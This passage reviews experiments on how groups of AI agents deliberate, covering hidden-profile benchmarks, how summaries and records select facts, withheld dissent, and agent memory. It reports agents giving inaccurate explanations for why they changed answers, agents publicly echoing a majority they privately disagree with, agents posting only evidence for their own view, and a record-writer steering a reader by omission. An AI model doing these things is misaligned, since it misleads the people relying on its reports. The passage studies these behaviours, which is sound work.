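Agents' explanations for changing their answers are unreliable. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers they had changed in a group. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model discuss 2,400 questions. They compared these agents with others that reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's answers, because an agent may change its mind simply from having more time to compute. The researchers then took agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading the latest messages, before they had written any reasoning of their own.

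With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the new one in 65% of the changes made in discussion and 22% of those made alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, an agent had adopted its new answer before writing the argument for it. Minutes that gave the argument as the reason for the change would be misleading, even if they quoted it exactly.

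The peers' reasoning had more effect than their bare answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, reading only the reasoning made a peer's answer about 3.7 times more likely relative to the agent's own, while reading only the answer made it 1.8 times more likely. A summary that keeps each member's conclusion but drops their reasons would therefore weaken a well-argued minority view. Crediting a peer's text to the agent itself made the text's answer two to four times more likely, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

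The researchers also traced influence inside the models. A language model uses earlier text mainly through attention, which lets each new word depend on selected words before it. Blocking attention to the peers' messages removed all of their measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% in Qwen, which has additional layers that carry information forward another way. A developer who monitored only attention would miss some of the peers' influence in a model like Qwen.

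Discussion made the groups agree more without making them much more accurate. Compared with a simple vote on the agents' first answers, it raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. But compared with agents working alone for the same number of rounds, it increased unanimous wrong answers by 3 to 7 points. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters:

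n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents in whether they are right or wrong. Three agents that err independently count as three voters, and three that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of discussion left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, while agents working alone kept between 1.7 and 2.1.

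In this study, groups that began with two agents against one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A final decision maker who joined late and read minutes of only the last round would see three agents in agreement and could mistake this for three independent judgments. The models were small, and larger ones may keep their own answers more often.

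## Experiments on what the record keeps and how AI agents read it

A private fact can fail to affect an AI group's decision because the agent who holds it never states it, the record omits it, or the final decision maker gives it too little weight. Researchers have recently begun to test these causes separately, mostly with hidden-profile tasks.

### Where AI groups lose evidence

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route after heavy rain. They all know that West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, are ready to take people in. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows a different fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel,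 and a fire has stopped the truck. The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

The researchers wrote three of the tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with every fact was right 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

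On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to people, discussion recovered about half of the accuracy that human groups lost when the facts were split among members, but only 31% of what groups of GPT-4.1 agents lost. Agents given every fact were right 73.3% of the time, more often than people were. When the facts were split, discussion raised the agents' accuracy only from 0.8% to 23.3%. The conditions weren't identical, since people chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers, while the agents' instructions limited each message to one or two sentences.

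More discussion didn't solve the problem. The agents' accuracy peaked after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20.

To find out where the evidence was being lost, the researchers tested two changes on 18 of the tasks. In one version, software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In the other, an extra agent acted as a secretary and, after each round, summarized what the others had disclosed.

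| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| All facts revealed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so their main failure was not stating them. The secretary could only summarize what somebody had said, yet it raised Gemini's accuracy by 54 percentage points. The Gemini agents may have overlooked facts already in the conversation, or the summary may have prompted them to add new ones. The test shows that a summary can help a group, but it doesn't show how much power the summary's writer has, because the researchers never varied who wrote the summary or who could read it.

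In *Silo-Bench* (2026), agents failed at a later step. They gathered much of the information they needed but couldn't combine it. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more agents never succeeded, although their answers were partly correct. HiddenBench tasks usually involve only four private facts, which are much easier to combine.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the problems in *TeamGym* from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 points lower when the crucial facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find those facts in longer documents. In these teams, a coordinator chose who spoke and made the final decision. On finance problems, some coordinators asked questions that were too narrow, and broader questions, or none at all, brought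 out more evidence. Whoever runs a discussion can therefore keep facts out of the record by asking questions that are too narrow.

### Choosing among true facts

HiddenBench can't show which facts a record should keep, because the facts that reveal the right answer are always private. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* demonstrates this using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On HiddenBench tasks, the model was right 91% of the time with a record of only the private facts, 6% with only the shared facts, and 35% with an empty record. Any rule that favours rarely mentioned facts will look excellent on such tasks. The researchers therefore built a second benchmark, CrossProfile, in which the useful facts may be private or shared.

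In one CrossProfile task, four agents choose a supplier of hospital scanners. Price, electrical safety and repair response count equally, and all 12 facts are true:

| Role | Facts |
|---|---|
| Support for the right choice, Ostrava | Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit. Its engineers reach any ward within four hours. Its price is about 8% below the other bids. Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair callouts last year. Hallum raised its invoices by 11% after the first year. |
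| Decoys that favour Hallum | Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection. Its engineers reached 90% of callouts within two hours. Ostrava failed a leakage test on one batch of scanners under its previous contract. |
| Irrelevant | Hallum runs an apprenticeship scheme. A burst pipe flooded Ostrava's headquarters. A third bidder, Brightline, prints its manuals in large type. A design magazine criticised Ostrava's logo. |

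A favourable fact adds one point to a supplier's score and an unfavourable one subtracts one. With all 12 facts, Ostrava scores 3 − 1 = 2, Hallum scores 2 − 2 = 0, and Brightline scores 0. Ostrava's lead over Hallum in any record is the number of support facts minus the number of decoys, which is 5 − 3 = 2 when the record has all 12 facts.

The researchers separately varied whether the support facts, the decoys and the irrelevant facts were shared by all four agents or private, with each fact held by one agent. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each of 60 scenarios, or 480 tasks, without changing the wording of the facts. In the version that most resembles a classic hidden profile, the decoys are shared and everything else is private. The reverse version has shared support facts and private decoys.

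The agents follow a script and state every fact they hold. A selection rule then cuts the record to about 60% of the full list's length. A separate final decision maker, running on the same model, sees only the question, the options and the shortened record. The researchers compared five rules.

*Rarest first* keeps the facts that the fewest agents stated. In the classic version of the scanner task, it would keep the nine private facts, which include every reason to choose Ostrava and none to choose Hallum. In the reverse version with private irrelevant facts, it would start with the three decoys and the four irrelevant facts, leaving room for only one or two of the five support facts. The reader would then probably choose Hallum.

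*First mentioned* keeps facts in the order they came up. The first speaker states all the shared facts, so in the classic version the three decoys enter the record early. If the other places in the record went to the apprenticeships, the manuals, the logo and Ostrava's low price, Hallum would be ahead by two.

*Relevant first* asks the model which facts concern the stated criteria and gives those priority, starting with the rarest. This removes the logo but brings back Hallum's clean safety inspections, which are relevant. On Qwen, the filter also recognised 77% of the relevant facts in favour of an option but only 48% of those against one, so it might keep Hallum's two-hour repairs and leave out the nine-day wait, although both concern repairs.

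Under *Summary*, the model writes a short account of the discussion. It is told to keep every distinct piece of evidence and make no recommendation, but this account too could omit the nine-day wait if space ran out. *Random* picks facts by chance, so the selection could favour either supplier. It is a baseline for the other rules.

The table lists the accuracy of Qwen first, then of Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The irrelevant facts are private in both individual versions.

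| Record | Average of all eight versions | Classic: support private, decoys shared | Reverse: support shared, decoys private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64%, 63% | 97%, 97% | 22%, 18% |
| First mentioned | 61%, 62% | 26%, 31% | 96%, 96% |
| Relevant first | 73%, 75% | 74%, 77% | 67%, 78% |
| Summary | 72%, 59% | 56%, 51% | 91%, 71% |
| Random | 65%, 63% | 54%, 62% | 76%, 72% |
| All 12 facts | 73%, 73% | 54%, 56% | 91%, 85% |
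| Empty | 42%, 31% | 42%, 31% | 42%, 31% |

Rarest first was no better than random on average. It in effect assumes that the decoys are widely known. The researchers also ran two larger models with reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all 60 scenarios and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 30. On all four models, rarest first's advantage over random differed by 28 to 41 points between shared and private decoys.

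Relevant first had the best average of the shortened records, but in the classic version it was 20 points less accurate than rarest first on Llama, 22 on Qwen and 32 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A better filter wouldn't have prevented this, because decoys are relevant by definition. Even when the researchers supplied perfect relevance labels, the loss was between 23 and 31 points.

Accuracy depended on the balance of the facts in the record. When the record left Ostrava or its equivalent two points behind, Qwen chose correctly 14% of the time and Llama 10%. Both models were right 76% of the time with a two-point lead and 96% with a lead of four or more. Once the researchers took this lead and the tone of the irrelevant facts into account, the rule that had produced the record made no detectable difference.

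A balanced record doesn't guarantee an accurate decision, though. In the classic version, both models were far more accurate with only the rarest facts than with all 12. A hospital that relied on the shorter record would choose the right supplier without learning that the supplier had once failed a leakage test. "Right" here means agreeing with a simple points system that the decision prompt didn't spell out. A real hospital might reasonably care more about the failed test than about an 8% discount.

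### Counting the names beside a fact

With the record of all 12 facts, Qwen was right 21 percentage points more often when the support facts were originally shared than when they were private, and Llama 14 percentage points more often. Who originally held which fact shouldn't matter, because this record gives the correct option a two-point lead in every version.

Much of the difference came from the contributor tags, because a shared fact carried four names and a private fact only one. In the classic version, removing the tags raised accuracy by 14 points on Qwen, 13 on Llama and 24 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which went from 73% to 97%. Shuffling the tags at random while keeping the facts in the same order raised accuracy by about 13 points on both Qwen and Llama, so the order of the facts can't explain the effect.

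CrossProfile's record listed each fact once, with the names of everyone who stated it. The final decision maker gave extra weight to those names, so double counting could still occur without repeated entries.

This is often sensible, because if four people independently notice that a supplier is slow, their agreement is evidence. In CrossProfile, however, the researchers had given the same fact to all four agents, so three of the names added no evidence, and the final decision maker had no way to know that. Where the support facts were shared and the decoys private, removing the tags lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points. The tags increased the influence of widely known facts, whether or not those facts pointed to the right answer.

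Ownership had a smaller overall effect on the larger DeepSeek models. On the 30 scenarios that all four models completed, the advantage of shared over private support facts in a complete, tagged record was 18 points on Qwen, 13 on Llama, 6 on V4.1-Flash and 7 on V4-Pro. These figures average over versions with shared and private decoys, so they can be small even though tags misled V4.1-Flash badly in the classic version.

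Explaining where the copies came from may not help every reader. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), AI judges read news reports containing lies about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more of the lies when three outlets reported them instead of one, and ignored a note that the reports shared a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account.

Someone writing the record could also invent support for a remark. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the transcript confirms that source. If Ruth listed two colleagues as sources for a remark that only she had made, an AI reader might well believe it more.

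### Facts that nobody states

CrossProfile's scripted agents stated everything they knew, which real agents rarely do. CrossProfile therefore also included a test in which agents discussed the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. A final decision maker then received the full transcript, every fact, or nothing.

| What the final decision maker read | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
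| Full transcript | 22% | 34% | 26% |
| Nothing | 34% | 37% | 36% |
| Every fact | 70% | 62% | 90% |

Most of the tasks have three options, so a reader without notes did about as well as guessing. The transcript lowered accuracy further, though only slightly on Llama. The agents had stated almost none of their private facts in full (0% on Qwen, 2.4% on Llama and 1.7% on DeepSeek). The researchers counted these by matching text, so they may have missed paraphrased facts, but the low accuracy suggests that the agents shared little of the decisive evidence. With so little evidence to choose from, no selection rule did detectably better than another.

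Asking for evidence earlier helped one of the two models the researchers tested. They told agents to state the concrete observations they had received and then recommend an option. This prompt raised the accuracy of a Llama reader with the full transcript from 31% to 56%. Asking for a full and careful reply raised it only to 38%, which could be due to chance, so the evidence prompt did more than lengthen the replies. With the evidence prompt, Qwen's accuracy rose from 30% to 36%, which could also be due to chance.

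The prompt also gave the writer of the record more influence, because accuracy depended more on what the writer kept when the agents disclosed more. In the original Llama discussions, accuracy with the rarest-first, first-mentioned and summary records differed by at most about three percentage points. When agents stated their evidence first and held back their recommendations, accuracy was 57% with the rarest-first record, 53% with the summary and 23% with the first-mentioned record.

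### Evidence that agents keep back

A group could let every member add to the record directly. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a hiring panel of five AI agents in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Each finding about the two candidates is positive and counts equally. Every agent reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panellist also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so the weaker one leads four to three. Some panellists have four private findings for the stronger candidate instead of two, so for them the stronger one leads five to four.

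The panel talks for three rounds. In each round, every agent announces a recommendation and may choose one of its private findings to post on a board that all the agents can read. Two new findings for the stronger candidate would be enough to change the result of an ordinary panellist's count.

The researchers also asked each agent for an answer that nobody else would see. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the visible majority and it then publicly stated the majority's answer. Their mathematical model gives the rate of withholding above which a small correct minority dies out. Let c be the probability that an agent who disagrees withholds its view, a the probability that it then privately adopts the majority's answer, and γ the rate at which open disagreement corrects wrong answers, minus the rate at which it spoils right ones. Each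 round multiplies the correct minority by roughly

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

When a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate of withholding is 55%. The minority grows by about 5% a round if half of the dissenters withhold their views, and shrinks by about 6% a round if 60% do.

Across nine models, the further withholding rose above the critical rate, the less discussion improved on a simple majority vote. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and in a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required agents to combine documents. To check that withholding was the cause, Mansuri and colleagues replaced every agent's public answer with the visible majority's answer. This nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion for the four models they tested. Replacing public answers with private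 ones helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answer publicly and privately.

Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning before answering halved conformity to a wrong majority. In the hiring panel, however, reasoning models that went along with the majority in public often adopted its answer in private too, which lowered the critical rate. The researchers also ran six of the models with reasoning off or reduced, and all six gained more from discussion that way.

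The reasoning models also tended to post findings on the board that supported their own recommendation and withhold evidence for the correct one. GPT-4o-mini more often got enough evidence onto the board but used it less well. The group's accuracy is roughly the product of how often the board contains enough evidence and how often the group then answers correctly. For example, a model with rates of 40% and 90% would be right 36% of the time, while a model with rates of 70% and 60% would be right 42% of the time, even though it reasons less well.

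The mathematical model tracks only the agents' answers, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong initial majority. Those recoveries happened when private findings reached the board. For Ruth's panel, recording a colleague's dissenting vote in the minutes may therefore be less useful than recording the fact behind it.

The measure of withholding is imperfect because an agent's private answer is only another output from a slightly different prompt, not direct evidence of a belief. The count also includes agents who switched because new evidence had persuaded them. The agents could exchange only recommendations and findings, so the experiment can't show what effect a good argument would have had.

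### Following single claims through a discussion

A group's final decision doesn't show much of what happens to its information during the discussion. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, split every message into single claims and followed them from one stage of a discussion to the next. Five GPT-4o-mini agents discussed 40 short news items. They considered causes, consequences, reactions and possible responses in four separate discussions, each with four stages. A language model judged which claims matched, which came from the news item, and which survived.

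Jiang and colleagues varied which contributions each agent saw. In some formats, the agents repeatedly read a pool of everybody's contributions. These formats included two forms of the Delphi method, in which a moderator agent compiled anonymous feedback. In the relay format, each agent received one anonymous item, responded to it and passed it on. The researchers scored how similar the agents' claims were, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical claims and attitudes.

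With the simplest instructions, both kinds of group started at 0.36. By the end of a discussion, the pooled groups had risen to an average of 0.63 and the relay groups had fallen to 0.29. The pooled groups averaged between 10 and 11 distinct claims at a time, compared with about 14 in the relay groups. New claims also lasted longer in the relay groups, even though fewer agents knew about them. A pool brings members together but loses some of the variety that a record might otherwise preserve.

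Protecting unusual views also left less of the original news in the agents' statements. In one pooled format, Jiang and colleagues added instructions to share new ideas equally and protect views that few agents held. The number of distinct claims rose from 10.4 to 13.2, but the score for retaining the original news fell from 0.77 to 0.51. They suggest that new details displaced old ones because the agents' messages had limited space. Rarest-first selection is similar because each unusual fact takes the place of a common one.

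At the end, each agent privately summarized its own contributions to all four discussions. The average similarity score in the simple pooled formats dropped from 0.63 to 0.39. Some of the drop is probably because the summaries had to compress more material. But the drop also suggests that a group's account of a discussion can depend heavily on which member writes it. The study can't show whether this would change a decision. All the agents read the same news, none of the questions had a right answer, and all the discussions used one model.

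### How much power selection gives

The classic version of CrossProfile most clearly measures how much a writer can influence a reader by selection alone. The agents' statements and the reader stay the same, and only the record changes. Qwen was right 26% of the time when the record kept the first facts mentioned and 97% of the time when it kept the rarest, a difference of 71 points. For Llama, the difference was 66 points. The records contained no false statements, and the rules for selecting facts didn't use the right answer. A writer can therefore have this much influence without knowing the right answer.

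However, the reader in this test was unusually dependent on the record. The final decision maker hadn't attended the discussion, was instructed to use only the information it received, and wasn't told how many facts were missing. Unlike the sceptical colleagues in the disclosure models, it couldn't treat an omission as suspicious. Ruth's panel, by contrast, had attended its discussion. At the other extreme, the choice of rule made almost no difference in the researchers' free discussions because the agents had disclosed so little.

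No selector in these experiments had a goal of its own. The CrossProfile rules were either mechanical or based on a model's judgement of relevance, and the instructions for the summary called for completeness. The agents on the hiring panel favoured evidence for their current recommendation, but they had no stake in either candidate. A writer who wanted Hallum to win the scanner contract could keep the three decoys and the four irrelevant facts, which would put Ostrava three points behind. Qwen and Llama chose correctly only 10% to 14% of the time even when the right option was two points behind.

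Language models can pursue such a goal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that AI senders with a goal can steer AI receivers by choosing what to reveal, without deceiving them, and that stronger models do this better. That experiment didn't involve a group's record, but CrossProfile could be adapted to test one. A researcher would keep the discussion fixed and have one agent write the record after being told which supplier to favour. Telling only some readers about that preference would show whether those who know about it can correct for it.

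## Experiments on how long AI agents remember

The records in the CrossProfile experiments covered a single discussion. Agents with persistent memory may carry a record from one exchange to the next, and researchers can set how much of it the agents keep. Most experiments give every agent in a group the same setting, so they show more about how memory changes groups than about how it changes one member's influence.

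### Agreeing on a meaningless word

In the naming game, agents repeatedly exchange labels for the same object until they all use the same one. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the game to find out which model leads a mixed group. The labels were random strings such as "fmhja", so no label was correct and training gave the models no reason to prefer one.

Each agent's memory holds the last H labels it has heard. At every step, the software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker reads its memory and says one label, and the listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest. The main experiment had 24 agents with H = 20, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent started with a memory full of one label, which was different for each model.

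In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In four families, the researchers put twelve agents of a larger model against twelve of a smaller one, and the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, fairly close to the third expected by chance. Since there was no correct label, accuracy can't justify the larger models' extra influence.

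Longer memories slowed agreement. The number of exchanges needed grew roughly as H raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.9, so groups with H = 40 needed about 3 to 5.5 times as many exchanges as groups with H = 6. Longer memories also tended to help the largest model. The table shows how often the largest of three Gemma 4 models won.

| Agents in the group | H = 6 | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
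| 3 | 50% | 64% | 69% | 72% |
| 6 | 53% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 12 | 39% | 61% | 53% | 67% |
| 24 | 42% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

Each percentage comes from 36 runs, so the drop from 83% to 78% is only two runs. In groups of six, memory length hardly mattered. In contests between two models, the larger Qwen 2.5 model's win rate rose from 56% at H = 6 to 92% at H = 40. GPT-5's win rate against GPT-5 mini did not rise. It was 67% at H = 6 and 62% at H = 20.

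Minegishi and colleagues explain the larger models' success by their "assertion strength", which measures how much a model exaggerates the majority in its memory. If label k takes up a share mₖ of an agent's memory, the agent says it with probability

xₖ = mₖ[1 + w(mₖ − Σmₗ²)],

where w is the assertion strength and the sum covers all the labels. An agent with w = 0 says each label as often as it appears in memory. Suppose one label fills 60% of the memory and another fills 40%, which makes the sum 0.52. The agent then says the more common label 60% of the time if w is 0, 72% if w is 2.52 and 77% if w is 3.44. The last two values are the estimates for the smallest and largest Gemma 4 models. Assertion strength rose with size in all three families for which the researchers report it, but they estimated it from the same runs it was meant to explain, so it has yet to predict a new result.

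A simple calculation suggests why longer memory might favour such models. If 60% of the labels in circulation are A, then A is in the majority in 68% of random samples of five labels and 83% of samples of 21. An agent that always repeats the majority would therefore say A more often if it remembered more. An agent with w = 0 would say A 60% of the time on average, whatever the length of its memory. A longer memory also makes a few stray labels less likely to push an assertive agent off the label it started with. Minegishi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

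The experiment shows that agents with equal memory can have unequal influence because they use that memory differently. It doesn't test what happens when one agent remembers more than the others. Assertion strength differs from anchoring to an initial view in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, because an assertive agent repeats whatever dominates its memory, even if it didn't start with that view.

### Remembering oneself and one's neighbours

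The agents in that game remembered only what they heard. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes another naming game, in which the agents also stored the words they said themselves. A record of its own statements could make an agent more consistent, and *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) reports such an effect in discussions about funding. Agents that remembered their past opinions changed their minds less abruptly than agents that knew only their current opinion. When they began in agreement, they also tended to end closer to where they had started. This supports the assumption that a record of one's own views increases anchoring, although the experiment didn't give some agents a record and leave others without one.

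The effect of memory also depends on who talks to whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents in networks where each had three neighbours. In every round, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions, including both agents' choices and whether they matched.

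The researchers compared four "decentralised" networks, in which any agent could reach any other in a few steps, with four "centralised" ones, which had longer paths and often tight clusters. Even the centralised networks had no hub that everyone reported to. The table shows the share of matching choices in the last 50 of 1,600 rounds, and how many rounds passed before the number of letters in use settled.

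| Network | Matches, memory of 2 | Matches, memory of 10 | Rounds to settle, memory of 2 | Rounds to settle, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

Longer memory reduced coordination most in the decentralised networks. In the centralised networks it made groups settle much faster, but often on several different letters. Neighbours who met repeatedly built up a long history of agreement, which gave them little reason to adopt another cluster's letter. An observer who saw only that the discussion had gone quiet might mistake this split for consensus.

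Agents that linked otherwise separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did, and the gap was larger with a memory of five or ten than with a memory of two. They heard conflicting letters from different sides, and with a long memory they retained those conflicting letters for longer. Someone like Ruth, who hears from every faction, may likewise find it harder to settle on a view. But the study measured matching, and these agents might have influenced their neighbours without matching them often.

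Every agent in a run used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of Gemini's decision points to two other models, which chose the same letter about 95% of the time, so the way agents respond to their memories probably isn't specific to Gemini. But the result differs from those of older simulations with simple rule-following agents. *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010) reports that limiting memory can slow agreement. In its simulations, an agent's memory is a list of candidate words, and an agent with a full list may drop a word that others are about to settle on.

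### Remembering who was useful

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), AI agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Everyone learns the players' roles after each game, and the agents keep their observations about each player for the next game. A player could therefore still have a bad reputation in a later game, even when on the honest side.

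*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such memories help a group find the members with evidence. For each factual question, a system called PeerMem gave six agents one passage each. Two passages contained evidence and four were distractors. The same two agents received the evidence every time, but nobody told the others which agents had it. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer over three rounds, each time after reading one agent's latest answer (possibly its own).

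A statistical program, separate from the language model, chose whose answer each agent read. It estimated from past results how useful each peer would be and added a bonus for peers whose usefulness was still uncertain. After every revision, the program received a score based on the correct answer. It learned over 40 questions, and the researchers then ran 40 new questions with its memory either kept or erased. They repeated this comparison 12 times with each of two models.

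The share of choices in which agents consulted another evidence holder rose by 4.9 percentage points on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points on Gemma-4-31B when the memory was kept. The answers did not detectably improve. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, the estimated change was −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to 0.6) and 0.2 points for Gemma (95% interval −0.6 to 1.0).

A small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Qwen agents without evidence gained about 5.5 points after reading an evidence holder's answer and 0.5 points after reading an answer from another agent without evidence. If five in every hundred consultations switched from another agent without evidence to an evidence holder, the expected gain would be about 0.25 points a round, or 0.7 over three rounds, which is well within the experiment's uncertainty.

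To benefit from consulting the right peer, an agent must also be able to tell that the peer is right. The agents exchanged answers averaging three or four words, without the passages or reasoning behind them. One agent with evidence correctly answered "Mumbai", but changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that from a peer with a distractor. Knowing better whom to ask may help more when agents can also show one another their evidence.

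The memory made agents' choices more concentrated. With Qwen, the spread was roughly that of choosing evenly among 4.7 agents, down from 5.1. This concentration made sense while the same two agents held the evidence. But if Ruth's panel remembered that Sam had been right about the last three hires, it might still turn to him when only Priya had spoken to the referee.

Chu and colleagues tested a similar change with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by moving the evidence to two agents that had previously held distractors. Answers then scored 1.5 points lower with memory kept than with memory erased (interval −2.8 to −0.2). When the evidence did not move, they scored only 0.1 points lower. The preplanned comparison of these two effects gave a difference of −1.4 points (interval −3.5 to 0.7). Because that interval includes zero, the experiment can't establish that moving the evidence made memory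 harmful.

After the evidence moved, agents with memory chose to reread their own answers five percentage points more often than agents without memory, so they did not simply keep consulting the old evidence holders. The old evidence holders may have learned that their own answers were good and kept relying on them. The program kept receiving scores based on the correct answers, which would help it unlearn an outdated habit, whereas a hiring panel gets no such feedback during a meeting.

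Memory can also change how much weight an agent gives to a peer it has already heard. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three debating agents a memory of past debates, including who had been right. To judge a peer, an agent retrieves similar debates and calculates

c = Σsₖzₖ / Σsₖ,

where sₖ is the similarity between the peer's current answer and its answer in debate k, and zₖ is 1 if that earlier answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the peer was right in all but the debate with similarity 0.8. Then c is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. The system labels a peer's message "high confidence" if c is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45.

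The whole system raised average accuracy over ordinary debate by 3.6 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 on Qwen3-8B and 2.1 on Gemma-3-4B. The gains were larger on questions that most agents got wrong at first. On such questions in engineering, agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one 41% of the time without labels and 26% with them, but the labels did not reduce this switching on economics questions. Jin and colleagues warn that a memory built from systematically mistaken debates could strengthen a wrong consensus. The labels also depend on someone knowing which past answers were right, which is often unclear in decisions such as hiring.

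### False memories that last

A group's influence may continue after the group has gone. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory of an event. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which the other agents had instructions to push a particular wrong answer.

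In one version, the agent under test answered straight after the discussion. In another, the system condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs and gave only that summary to the agent, which then answered alone in a new conversation. The table shows how often agents abandoned an initially correct answer in groups whose members had no special roles.

| Model | Straight after the discussion | Later, from the summary |
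|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |
| Average of all 13 models | 50.2% | 38.9% |

On average, most of the influence persisted even though there were no longer any peers to agree with. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, while Llama3.1-8B became more likely to give a wrong answer. A summary may remove the awkward arguments and hesitations that would have made a false claim look doubtful. It may also remove persuasive details, which could be why most models did better with a summary.

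The experiment took away the full discussion and the agent's peers at the same time. The researchers also didn't subtract the answers that a model would have changed anyway on a second attempt. To isolate the effect of the summary, they could have let some agents reread the full discussion without their peers and asked others the question again with no record.

Instructions can help an agent keep its correct answers. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to settle on what it knew before considering the group's claims, the share of correct answers it abandoned straight after a discussion fell from 46% to 18%. However, a Llama model trained only to resist false claims abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when its peers were also correct, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever they said. Adding examples of helpful peers to the training reduced that share to 1.1%.

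### When one agent remembers more

No published experiment appears to have given one agent in a deliberating group a longer memory than the others, or the only memory, and measured how much this changed the group's answer. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tests cooperation. Its agents played games of up to 500 rounds in which they could do well together but each could gain by exploiting the others. When all the agents had memories of the same length, extending those memories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

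The researchers then mixed agents that could see the last 80 rounds with agents that could see only the last two. In a two-player trust game, these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both agents had short memories. Within the mixed pairs, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, replacing short-memory agents with long-memory ones reduced the group's total payoff.

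The long-memory agents therefore changed the outcome, but their partners did not fully adopt their behavior. A single short-memory agent playing with two long-memory agents still cooperated more than they did, by 33 points with GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment does test unequal memory, but the players never had to agree on an answer. An agent can ruin a joint project by refusing to contribute, without persuading the others that it is right.

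The content of the memory mattered more than its length. Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

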